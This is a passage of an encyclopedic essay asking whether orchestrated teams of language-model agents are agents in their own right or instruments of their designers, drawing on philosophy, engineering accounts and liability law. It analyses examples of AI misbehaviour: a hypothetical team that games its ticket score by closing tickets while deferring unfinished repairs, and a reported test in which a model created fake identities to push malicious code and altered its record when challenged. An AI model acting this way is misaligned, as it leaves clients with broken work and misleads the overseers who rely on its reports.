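# Are Orchestrated Teams of AI Agents Agents Themselves, or Instruments of Those Who Orchestrate Them?

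## What an orchestrated team of AI agents is and what the question asks

An orchestrated team of AI agents is a group of artificial-intelligence programs that work on one task under an arrangement people designed. Nearly all such programs now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, including plans and computer code. Companies use these teams to write software, search literature and, in 2026, solve open problems in mathematics.

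People naturally speak of what such a team is trying to do. This may be literally true, if the team has goals of its own, or it may be shorthand for the goals of the people who built the team or of the separate programs inside it. The answer affects where to look when a team does something that nobody requested.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the current state of the task, then names a tool to use, such as a web search or a program that edits files. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the core components, and gives several conditions that end the loop, including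 a finished answer, an error and a limit on the number of turns. The guide's definition excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control the course of the work.

Most agents also have some memory outside the model. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, count memory among the pillars of an agent, alongside a profile (the role developers give it), planning and action. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls all the software around the model "scaffolding". A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and some memory, so that it can take steps towards a task.

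The OpenAI guide describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A human employee can also work independently on someone else's behalf, so the two are compatible, but the definition leaves open whose goal the work serves.

Developers have practical reasons for using more than one agent. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and a long job exceeds that limit. A single agent also tends to settle on one approach. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a feature that runs several copies of its coding agent together, gives code review as an example. One reviewer drifts towards one type of problem, while three reviewers with separate briefs cover security, speed and testing at once. Using more agents costs more, since each one reads and writes its own text. Anthropic advises starting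 with three to five.

### What the orchestration does

The team is the whole set of language-model agents working together, and its members are the individual agents. The orchestration layer consists of the prompts, routing code, shared memory and rewards that connect the members.

In one common pattern, a lead language model within the system reads the request, divides the task and assigns the parts. OpenAI's guide calls this the manager pattern and contrasts it with a decentralised one, in which agents hand the whole job over to one another. Developers can also split the task in advance by writing every branch and step as fixed code.

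Routing determines what each agent sees. In Anthropic's agent teams, a new member receives the general project files and a prompt from the lead model, but not the lead's conversation with the user. Members can then write to each other by name. Restricting what members see can be useful. The engineer Clement Pang has observed that reviewers who never saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spot an option its author missed, according to *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski's (2026) notes on a November event for people who run agents in large numbers.

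The team has to store its results where every member can reach them. Anthropic's teams use a list of tasks marked pending, in progress or completed, and the software stops members from claiming a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Pang's system, Intent, gives its agents a shared specification that they can read, search and edit as they work.

The last ingredient is a standard for good work. This is often a test or a gate. For example, Anthropic's users can attach a script that runs whenever a team member tries to mark a task complete and blocks the change if the work falls short. Developers can also turn the results of these checks into a reward, a number that further training pushes the model to increase.

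Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, write that the orchestration layer turns autonomous components into a "goal-directed collective". Their paper is a blueprint for business software, with units for planning, policy, control, shared state and quality checks. They assume that the system has objectives, which in the blueprint come from the business and its regulators. The planning unit divides up these objectives, and the policy unit constrains how members pursue them.

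Researchers in multi-agent systems, a field that studied interacting software agents decades before language models, are more sceptical. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) apply the field's usual test, under which an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and deals socially with other agents. They grant that language models do the first two but deny that most are social in the required sense, because developers train them individually to answer users, and cooperation comes from the orchestrator, the workflow or a prompt that contains another model's output. This criticism concerns the members and how they interact, so it does not rule out that the team as a whole is an agent, but it does show how much of the apparent teamwork may come from the orchestration.

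### One patch, from request to release

An invented case will make the later arguments easier to compare. A software company runs a team made up of a lead model, four coders, three reviewers and a shared ticket board. After the clocks change, the company's appointment program starts sending reminders an hour late, and a chain of clinics that uses it asks for a patch by Monday.

The lead model first reads its system prompt, the standing instructions written by the company's engineers, and then the request. The instructions call for small changes and forbid edits to patient records without a person's approval. The lead model puts five tickets on the board: reproduce the fault, correct the time calculation, repair the reminders already in the queue, add tests, and write a release note. It marks both repairs as dependent on reproducing the fault.

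The coders claim tickets. Each starts with an empty context window and receives its own system prompt, the ticket and the code, but not the clinics' letter or the lead model's reasoning. The coder assigned to the queued reminders has trouble with the repair. It fixes the simple cases, opens a new ticket labelled "follow-up" for the rest, and closes its original ticket.

The routing code sends the finished patch to three reviewers, one each for security, speed and test coverage. None of them sees the coders' notes. The routing code releases the patch if the tests pass and at least two reviewers approve. Two approve, and the patch goes out on Sunday. A week later the company records a score, the number of tickets that closed and stayed closed. Its engineers use the scores to choose between versions of the prompts and occasionally to train the model further.

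Goals enter this process at several points, from different people and for different lengths of time.

| Point of entry | What enters | Source | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's request | Correct reminders by Monday | The clinics | This job |
| System prompts | Small changes, protected records, one criterion for each reviewer | The company's engineers | Until they rewrite the prompts |
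| Tests and release rule | A patch that passes the tests and satisfies two reviewers | The company's engineers | Until they change the code |
| Model training | General tendencies, such as helpfulness and a readiness to call work finished | Whoever trained the model, often a different company | Every job the model does |
| Score or reward | Tickets that close and stay closed | The company's engineers | Later jobs, through the choice of prompts and further training |

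Suppose the "follow-up" becomes a habit. Over several months, the team splits every awkward repair into a quick patch and a second ticket, which the coders seldom claim. No prompt contains this instruction, and a coder working alone on the same fault repairs it fully. The score rises because the original tickets stay closed. The score, the model's training, the fact that no coder sees the client's letter, or all of these together could explain the habit. The central difficulty is to say what evidence would show that the goal behind the habit is the team's own, and what evidence would show that it comes from the orchestration.

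### Teams that companies have run

Real systems resemble the example to varying degrees. Anthropic described an early one in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published on 13 June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, when a user asks a question, a lead agent analyses it, settles on a strategy and launches several specialised subagents that search in parallel, and a further subagent handles citations. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, the lead agent saves its plan to memory so that the plan outlasts its context window, and a prompt steers each agent. The company's engineers wrote the instructions for planning, but nobody outside the system writes the plan for a given question.

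A later experiment had no lead model to assign the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build a working Linux operating system on three types of processor. The agents had a good deal of freedom in choosing jobs. Each claimed one by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next. But they had very little control over what counted as progress, because Carlini set the tests. He put most of his own effort into them, since the agents would solve whatever problem the tests set, including the wrong one. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel and kept overwriting one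 another's repairs, he changed the test setup so that each agent had different files to fix.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger team. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers set out to try their newest internal model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups worked on versions of the question that called for a proof, and others on versions that called for a disproof.

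Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other prize problems and added the new result to the agents' prompts. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and feed them back in new prompts. The group that succeeded had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. It found a solution, a smoothly forced flow that breaks down, about 88 hours after the first launch. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

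OpenAI's researchers write that the agents "surprised us" with the earlier result. The researchers had set that problem too, so their surprise was at what the agents could do. They also chose when to move agents and when to pool results, while the agents found the mathematics. OpenAI gives totals for messages and text but doesn't describe how thousands of agents divided the work inside a group, which is where one would look for anything like a collective plan.

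Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits AI in the headline and mathematicians at OpenAI in the line below, then refers to autonomous agents "under their direction". All three descriptions are reasonable, and each reflects a different view of who acted.

### Who or what "the orchestrator" is

The word "orchestrator" covers three different things, and arguments about instruments go wrong when a writer slides between them.

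The word "orchestrator" can mean the people or company that design and build the orchestration and set its task and rewards. Carlini is the orchestrator of the compiler project in this sense. It can also mean the code. In April 2026 OpenAI released Symphony, a written specification that turns a project-management board into a supervisor for coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, the system checks the board, gives each open task a workspace with an agent in it and restarts agents that crash or stall, while engineers review the results. Engineers also often use the word for a lead model, such as the lead agent in Anthropic's research system.

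The answer to the title question depends partly on who counts as the orchestrator. A hammer is an instrument of the carpenter and not of the toolbox, because a toolbox has no goals. Code that restarts stalled agents likewise has no evident goals for the agents to serve. A lead model may have goals, but it is part of the arrangement and takes instructions itself, so a coding agent that serves the lead model may still serve the designers through it. Whether the lead model counts as part of the team is a separate question. Unless the context shows otherwise, "the orchestrator" below means the designers.

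### Agent, instrument and group agent

An agent, in the minimal sense, is a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the basis of both. A system can be an agent in this sense without being conscious or morally responsible. An instrument is something whose activity serves someone else's goals. A group agent is an organised group that is itself an agent, in addition to its members.

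Engineers' use of the word "agent" does not settle whether something is an agent in this sense. The usual sign that a system has a goal is that it persists, trying another way when it meets an obstacle. In orchestrated teams, persistence can come from outside the models. Carlini's prompt told each agent to keep going until the work was perfect, but he notes that the agents had no choice, because his loop started a new session whenever one ended. Pang's Intent does something similar. Models often stop early because they believe they have finished, so the software gives them a hint when a completed task unlocks new ones, which in Wroblewski's notes "makes the model seem smarter than it is". An observer who saw only the output would think the team was determined, but part of its persistence comes from a few lines of code that the designers wrote. One could reply that the code is as much a part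 of the team as the models are.

People often conflate three questions about an orchestrated team of AI agents: whether the team as a whole is an agent, whose goals it pursues, and who is responsible for what it does. These questions can have different answers. A guide dog, for example, sees the kerb and stops, so it is an agent in the minimal sense. But its trainers chose much of what it aims at, and if it bites a passer-by, the legal claim is against a person.

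Likewise, if the clinics' patch deletes reminders, the company owes its client a remedy whether or not the team is an agent. In Anthropic's agent teams, permission requests go to the human user, and no member can consent on the user's behalf, even if it passes on a message that claims approval. This rule also establishes who is responsible without settling whether the team has goals. Carlini's worry about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked is also about responsibility for results, and it would remain if everyone agreed that his 16 agents were a tool.

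There are four competing positions on the first two questions. On the instrument view, a team's activity serves the goals of its designers and their clients, and the team's "goal" is shorthand for theirs. On the members-only view, the individual language-model agents are agents, and "the team" is just a name for what they do together. On the group-agent view, the organised whole can itself meet the conditions for agency that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out for human groups. On the fourth view, agency comes in degrees, and a team becomes more of an agent as it does for itself more of the work that outside support first did for it.

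## The view that the team is an instrument of its designers

On the instrument view, an orchestrated team of AI agents can do a great deal but has no wants of its own. The clinics want their reminders on time, the software company wants to keep its client, and the team is their means of getting these things. Most people who have argued for this kind of view were writing about ordinary computer systems or companies, before anyone ran language models in teams, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply here. The arguments concern where purposes come from, where actions begin, what an agent has at stake, and who answers for harm, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

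### Purposes that people put in

The ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), asked whether computers could be moral agents, that is, beings who can be responsible for what they do. She began from a standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause an outward event, such as a movement of the body, that can help or harm someone. Johnson accepts that a program's internal states cause its outputs, and that an output can hurt someone, for instance by switching off a life-support machine. But she denies that computers have mental states and, above all, the intention to act, which she ties to freedom. Two men may have the same beliefs about a woman and the same desire to stop her, yet only one picks up the gun. Johnson attributes the difference to a free choice. She does not think that randomness in a machine amounts to such a choice, since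 nobody can know whether it resembles human freedom in the way that matters.

That argument applies only to moral agency. To be an agent in the minimal sense, a system need only represent how things are and pursue goals, and it could do both without the kind of freedom Johnson describes. Her account of where a computer's purposes come from is more relevant to AI teams.

Johnson holds that artifacts really are directed at things in the world, a property she calls intentionality, because designers set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. The designer of a search engine does not have to foresee every query or page of results. The engine does nothing until a user with their own purpose types something in. So whenever a computer does something, a designer, an artifact and a user all contribute, and Johnson calls them a triad.

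Johnson's simplest example is a landmine. Years after a battle, a child steps on it and dies. Neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns from each attempt which techniques work best. Before long, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this does not change the program's relationship to them, because it "learns as it was programmed to learn".

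In later work with a co-author, Johnson applied the triad to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which US regulators uncovered in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and reduced emissions only then. Managers wanted a car that would pass the test and still perform well, engineers wrote software to do this, and the software adjusted the emissions. On this account, the agency behind the fraud belongs to all three together, but only the people contribute intentions. The software contributes causal power, as an alarm clock does when it wakes someone.

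The same work describes a hypothetical future Volkswagen whose managers replace the engineers with an advanced AI and tell it to pass the test without adding to the car's cost. The AI comes up with the same cheat. Anyone looking for the intentions behind the fraud then has to look to the managers who commissioned the AI and the people who built it. A longer chain of delegation makes this search harder, but the search always ends with people who delegated something.

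The lead model in the patch team is in much the same position as this imagined AI. It designs the division of work, but engineers wrote its system prompt and a company trained the underlying model. Tracing back to these people also partly explains the "follow-up" habit of splitting awkward repairs. The engineers picked a score that rises when tickets close and stay closed, and the company trained a model that is quick to call work finished. Nobody intended the habit, just as nobody intended to kill the child, but people's intentions help to explain both.

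But the landmine did to the child what its designer built it to do to anyone who stepped on it, whereas the "follow-up" habit defeats the engineers' purpose in choosing the score. The engineers' intentions explain why the team is under pressure to close tickets, but explaining why that pressure produces this habit requires facts about the model.

Critics of the argument say that the origin of a purpose does not determine who has it now. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List draws a comparison with parenthood. Parents do much to shape their children, but an adult child is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. Daniel Dennett goes further and argues that all purposes, including human ones, are derived.

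Defenders of the instrument view have a good answer to the comparison with parents, which is that designers, unlike parents, mostly keep control of what they made. The company's engineers can change the patch team's priorities within a day by rewriting its system prompts, and most of its goals last only as long as the engineers leave them in place. The argument from derived purposes is therefore much stronger when it rests on this continuing control than when it rests only on where the purposes came from. It would be weaker if a team kept a purpose after its designers had tried to remove it.

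### Actions that begin in persons

Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure turns the acts of individuals into acts of the corporation. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied in 1983 that corporations do not originate acts. In his sense, an act originates in whoever forms the intention to bring it about and then carries it out through bodily movements under their own direct control. A corporation has no body to move. When it closes a factory, particular people make the decision, sign the papers and lock the gates.

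According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Velasquez accepted that a corporation shapes its members' intentions. In 2003 he sharpened his objection by distinguishing intrinsic from "as-if" intentionality. A person's beliefs and purposes are intrinsic because they literally reside in a conscious mind. A group has them only in the as-if sense. People may describe the group by analogy with a person, or someone may declare that others should treat it as one, as the law does with companies. Neither the analogy nor the declaration creates another mind.

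Much of this applies easily to AI teams. The patch team can act only through its members and the code that connects them. A particular coder opened each "follow-up" ticket, and a particular run of the lead model wrote the plan. Someone who says that the team prefers quick patches is describing many small events by analogy with a person who has a preference. Velasquez would presumably say the same of the phrase "goal-directed collective", which engineers use for orchestrated systems.

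The search for the origin of a company's act ends with a human being, but in an AI team it ends with a language model running in a loop. If language models have no conscious minds, Velasquez's reasons for denying intentions to a company apply to them as well. Someone who thinks the models do have intentions can agree that the team originates nothing and conclude that its members do, which is the members-only view. Someone who denies that the models have intentions must trace the act back to the engineers. But no engineer formed the intention to open a "follow-up" ticket or opened it with their own hands, so by Velasquez's definition the ticket originates in nobody.

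A defender of the view can accept this result. People wrote the prompts, chose the score and started the system, and the ticket is a consequence of those acts, much as a flooded field is a consequence of opening a sluice. This account is harder to accept when the behaviour looks like planning, as when the lead model turned the clinics' letter into an ordered set of tickets. Even if that plan is only a consequence of those acts, it contains a good deal of reasoning about the task that no person did.

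List identifies a further difference between companies and AI systems. People make up a company, so its attitudes and actions depend on theirs, as a choir's sound depends on its singers. People only cause an AI system to exist and run. The same engineers, in the same state of mind, could start the patch team twice and get two different plans. Velasquez traces a group's actions to the people who compose it, but an AI team's designers are not among its members. The team's actions can be traced to them only through the causal link that Johnson describes, so the argument about where actions begin cannot establish the instrument view without the argument about where purposes come from.

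Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Velasquez holds that real intentions require a conscious mind, but the minimal sense of agency does not require one. He would say that the minimal definition is too weak, and List would say that it captures what economists and political scientists need to explain how firms and states behave. No observation of an AI team's behaviour would settle that dispute.

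### An agent with something at stake

Enactivists hold that agency grows out of the way a living thing keeps itself alive. The formulation that Fourie describes as the most widely used comes from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which gives three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. A system must have individuality, marking itself off from its surroundings instead of relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must have its own norms, which follow from what it needs to go on existing. And its relation to its surroundings must be asymmetric, in that it actively regulates the exchange between them.

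A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it because it would die without food, whether or not any observer thinks so. It also changes how it swims as the sugar concentration changes, while the water does nothing comparable.

The patch team does poorly on individuality. Engineers set its boundary by listing its members in a configuration file. If they delete a reviewer, the team does nothing to replace it. Some orchestration code, such as OpenAI's Symphony, restarts agents that crash, which looks a little like self-repair. But the agents' work does nothing to keep that code running, which depends on people who maintain it and pay for the computers.

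The team does no better on norms. A bad patch is bad for the clinics and, through them, for the company, but it is hard to say what would be bad for the team. A low score does threaten the survival of a version of the prompts, since the engineers keep the versions that score well and drop the others. But the engineers set that condition and could reverse it tomorrow by rewarding something else. As far as the example shows, the coders also do not adjust their work to protect the version of the prompts they are running under.

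The case for calling the team an agent is strongest on the asymmetry condition. Once started, the team decides which file to open, runs tests, reacts to the results and changes the company's software. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models and partly concede this point. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the model's own output increasingly shapes what it does. They accept that tools and loops strengthen this effect. A team should strengthen it further, because much of what each member reads is text that other members wrote.

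Overall, they still conclude that language models "fall decisively short". The models do not sustain themselves as individuals. Their standards come from reinforcement and from loss functions, the measures of error that developers choose for training. They are also fundamentally reactive, so even the gain in asymmetry does not make them agents. This conclusion concerns models and their extensions, but the reasons for it apply to an orchestrated team with little change.

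Something can fail to be an agent without being an instrument; a landslide, for example, is neither. The enactivist conditions therefore support the instrument view only when combined with Johnson's account. The team's activity is plainly directed at something, such as working reminders, and if nothing is good or bad for the team itself, that direction has to come from people for whom things can be good or bad.

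The argument sets a very demanding standard for agency. A chess program represents the board and picks moves that lead to a win, which is enough on the minimal definition, although the program has nothing to lose. An enactivist will reply that "winning" is a description we supply. The two sides disagree about whether a system can have a goal without having anything at stake. Anyone who thinks it can will take Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict to show only that language models are not much like living things, which few people ever doubted.

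### Who answers for the harm

The last argument for the instrument view is practical. If a team of AI agents is an agent in its own right, the people who built it may be able to blame it. An article on AIhub says that mislabelling a system's functional independence as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which quotes a press report of the case, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2022 the chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later refused the discount because its policy required the request before the flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument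 and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or a static page.

California has since ruled the argument out by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the US privacy organisation EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

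The law does less than this clause may suggest. Defendants can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or whether they could have foreseen the harm, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. These exceptions were missing from the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June 2025. Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that version because they said courts might read it as barring all such evidence. The committee replied that the bill blocked only the claim that AI had caused the harm on its own, and the final text makes this explicit. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The committee also knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully.

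Suppose the patch deletes reminders and the clinics sue in California. The software company cannot argue in its defense that its team did this by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the fault, or that the company that trained the model was partly to blame.

The statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs. The legislature thus accepted that a system may act autonomously, but barred defendants from relying on that fact. The statute does not declare that AI systems are mere tools, so someone who believes in group agency could consistently support it.

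Europe has less liability law specific to AI. Giessler (2026) notes in conference slides that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers defective software, but that in October 2025 the EU withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. The slides list harm that emerges without any defect as a gap in the product rules. The "follow-up" habit might be an example, since every component works as its makers intended.

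Some legal scholars want the law to recognise agency in AI. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts treat a system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without granting the system personhood or moral standing. They argue that this would achieve the practical aims of advocates of AI personhood while keeping people responsible.

Fourie separates legal agency entirely from moral agency. Moral agency concerns an agent's inner motives, while legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, which a newborn baby has even though it cannot sign a contract. Fourie combines the distinction between legal and moral agency with two others, individual or collective and human or non-human, and sorts the eight combinations by how widely people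 accept them.

| Combination | Standing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | Conventional | An adult who keeps or breaks a promise |
| Individual, legal, human | Conventional | An adult who signs a contract |
| Collective, legal, non-human | Conventional | A corporation that owns property and can sue |
| Collective, moral, human | Contested | A nation that bears guilt for a war |
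| Collective, legal, human | Contested | A people that owes reparations |
| Collective, moral, non-human | Contested | A corporation that deserves blame |
| Individual, legal, non-human | Controversial | An animal or an AI system with duties in law |
| Individual, moral, non-human | Controversial | An AI system that deserves blame |

Fourie discusses AI systems as individuals. A team of them is a collective with no human members, so it would be classed with the corporation, whose legal agency rests entirely on convention. Legislatures and courts gave corporations that agency, and none has given it to a team of AI agents. Their treatment of corporations does show that they can make a collective answerable without first deciding whether it has a mind. Fourie would consider legal agency for sufficiently capable AI systems only in addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

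List worries about the opposite danger, that the humans' shares of responsibility will add up to too little. His example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to match the deaths. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. On the definition List uses, a gap occurs when an entity with only minimal agency does something, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Treating the ferry company as responsible would have closed the gap.

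List expects similar gaps with AI systems. On his account, people are responsible for what a system does only so far as they operated it knowingly, authorised its use or designed it. They may do all of this carefully and the system may still cause harm. To stop people escaping responsibility because "the algorithm did it", he proposes that regulators license autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. To be fit, a system must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the information it needs, and control its choices. Where no system meets this standard, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong, as food producers sometimes do. Insurance or other assets would guarantee payment.

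This is a direct reply to the practical argument for the instrument view. If the rules assign liability in advance, calling a system an agent doesn't release anyone from it.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, attacks both halves of the rule. Moral AI may be technically out of reach, and insisting on it could keep useful systems out of hospitals, where human doctors already make many errors. The author argues that transferring liability is unfair because, by List's account, the people who would pay are not fully responsible. The author also asks why a responsibility gap must be filled if nobody is the right person to fill it, since List agrees that we don't blame a hurricane just because there is no one else to blame. The people who run a company agreed to take on legal responsibility for it, but no one stands out as the person to hold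 liable for a medical program that keeps learning after its sale, because the programmers have lost contact with it and the hospital cannot follow every change. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without blaming anyone.

This last objection is weaker for orchestrated teams than for medical devices. Engineers at the company that runs the patch team still write its prompts, set its release rule and look at its score every week. They are obvious candidates for liability, and ordinary company law already applies to them through their employer. The comment says that the most plausible version of List's scheme would only apply such law. No-fault insurance would compensate the clinics but give the engineers little reason to change a score that rewards unfinished repairs.

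The argument from responsibility is therefore right about the danger that people would misuse the description of the team as an agent, but such misuse is no evidence that the description is false. California's law and List's proposal deal with the misuse in different ways, and neither depends on denying that the team is an agent.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The main difficulty for the instrument view is that designers often cannot predict what a team will do, or explain it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their agents had surprised them with a result about frictionless fluids. Single models have produced less welcome surprises. Fourie cites an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released. During a cyber-security test, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and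 tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

List quotes Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the manufacturer of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its behaviour and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. List thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse a manufacturer. Johnson argues that people who release a program they do not understand are taking a risk, and that people are responsible for the risks they take. On her account, their ignorance of exactly how the program works "makes no difference" to their part in it.

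Her answer works well when the means are surprising. People use many instruments, such as search engines, because they don't know what the result will be. OpenAI set some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof because the researchers did not know which was possible, and either result would have served their purpose. In law, too, a lack of foresight may reduce a designer's liability, which is why California kept foreseeability as a defence, but it doesn't make the product someone else's.

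The answer works less well when the end itself is the surprise. The "follow-up" habit leaves the clinics with broken reminders and the company with an unhappy client, so if the team is an instrument, it is hard to say whose goals the habit serves. A defender can reply that the team is a badly adjusted instrument, just as a clock that runs fast is still a clock. On this view, the habit serves the score the makers chose, although that score was a poor stand-in for what they wanted. This is plausible as long as the score explains the habit. If the habit came from the model's training or from the way the members interact, the engineers' intentions would explain very little of it. Johnson tied the landmine to its makers because their intentions explain what it did, so this reason for tying the team to its engineers weakens as their intentions explain less of what the team does.

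The claim that a program learns only as its programmers arranged has a deeper problem. The worm's programmer specified what counted as success, but nobody specifies a language model's dispositions one by one. Its developers choose the training text, the procedure and the rewards, and then find out what dispositions the model has. Johnson's sentence remains true of such a model in the sense that people set up the process. But in that sense it is true of every artifact anyone could build, as she acknowledges when she writes that future computer systems will be the products of human behaviour no matter how independently they behave.

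If so, nothing a team did could count as evidence that it had a goal of its own, and this form of the instrument view is a decision about how to use words. A more modest form makes the testable claim that the team's purposes follow those of its designers and change when the designers change them. The teams that companies run today give this form considerable support, because a new prompt or a new test redirects their work within hours. It would be seriously weakened if engineers stopped rewarding closed tickets and rewrote the prompts, but the coders kept splitting their repairs and looking for new ways to do it.

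## The view that only the members are agents

When a team does something that its designers neither wanted nor rewarded, the obvious place to look for the cause is inside the team. In the patch example, a particular coder opened the "follow-up" ticket. On the members-only view, that coder is an agent because it reads its situation, pursues a goal and tries another way when something blocks it. The team is an arrangement of such agents, as a queue is an arrangement of people, and "the team wants to close tickets" is shorthand for what several members want and do.

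Philosophers developed this position for human groups. H. D. Lewis applied it to blame, and Michael Bratman applied it to acting together.

### Many crimes instead of one

In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) argued that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. In his main example, a confirmed criminal and a reluctant novice burgle a house. An acquaintance with a grudge against the owner gave them useful information, someone else covers their escape, and a "receiver" sells the goods. Lewis denies that all five share the responsibility, because "it is not one crime that we have but many". Each person's guilt matches their own part, and the informer, whom the law may never reach, could be the worst of them.

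Lewis also discusses a poor woman who steals a loaf for her starving children. Another writer had blamed the social structure, but Lewis answers that a structure is an abstraction and cannot bear responsibility. In his view, the woman alone is responsible for the theft, and other people are responsible, as individuals, for leaving her in need. He would presumably deny that "the orchestration" was to blame for a bad patch, and ask which engineer chose the score and what each of the others did.

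Lewis was writing about moral guilt, which he limited to people who did what they thought was wrong. A coder that opens a second ticket may have no thought of doing wrong. Lewis's work therefore provides a method for studying AI teams, which is to take anything people say a group did and look for the individual acts behind it.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that this method leaves nothing out. She is responding to List and Pettit, whose arguments draw on votes in which a group's judgement departs from its members' judgements. Spiegel compares talk of group agents to the gas laws. Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure is much easier than tracking every particle, but the laws reduce to the statistics of the particles. Similarly, she argues, "the group decided" is a convenient summary of what synchronised individuals did.

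The comparison does not establish Spiegel's conclusion. Physicists who accept the reduction still think gases have temperatures. Likewise, if the members' behaviour fully explained the team's, we would know where the team's goal came from, but it would not follow that the team had no goal.

### Bratman's conditions and the patch team

Some groups coordinate without a common aim. Spiegel cites the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of chimpanzees hunting monkeys, in which each chimpanzee positions itself in relation to the others but wants the catch for itself. Bratman asks what people add when they really act together. According to Shapiro's *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), Bratman rejects the idea of a group mind as metaphysically extravagant and builds shared intentions out of individual intentions.

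Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the example of two people travelling to Boston. They share an intention to go together when:

1. Each intends that they both travel to Boston, in a thin sense of "together" that would also cover two strangers on the same plane.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the car trunk would not count.
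3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely in the open, so that each can find it out.

These intentions can be tacit. It may be enough that each traveller is disposed to help with the other's luggage and to regret getting in the way. Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient for joint action, and he allows that other mechanisms could also produce it.

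Consider the coder who corrects the time calculation, the coder who repairs the queued reminders, and the reviewer who checks speed.

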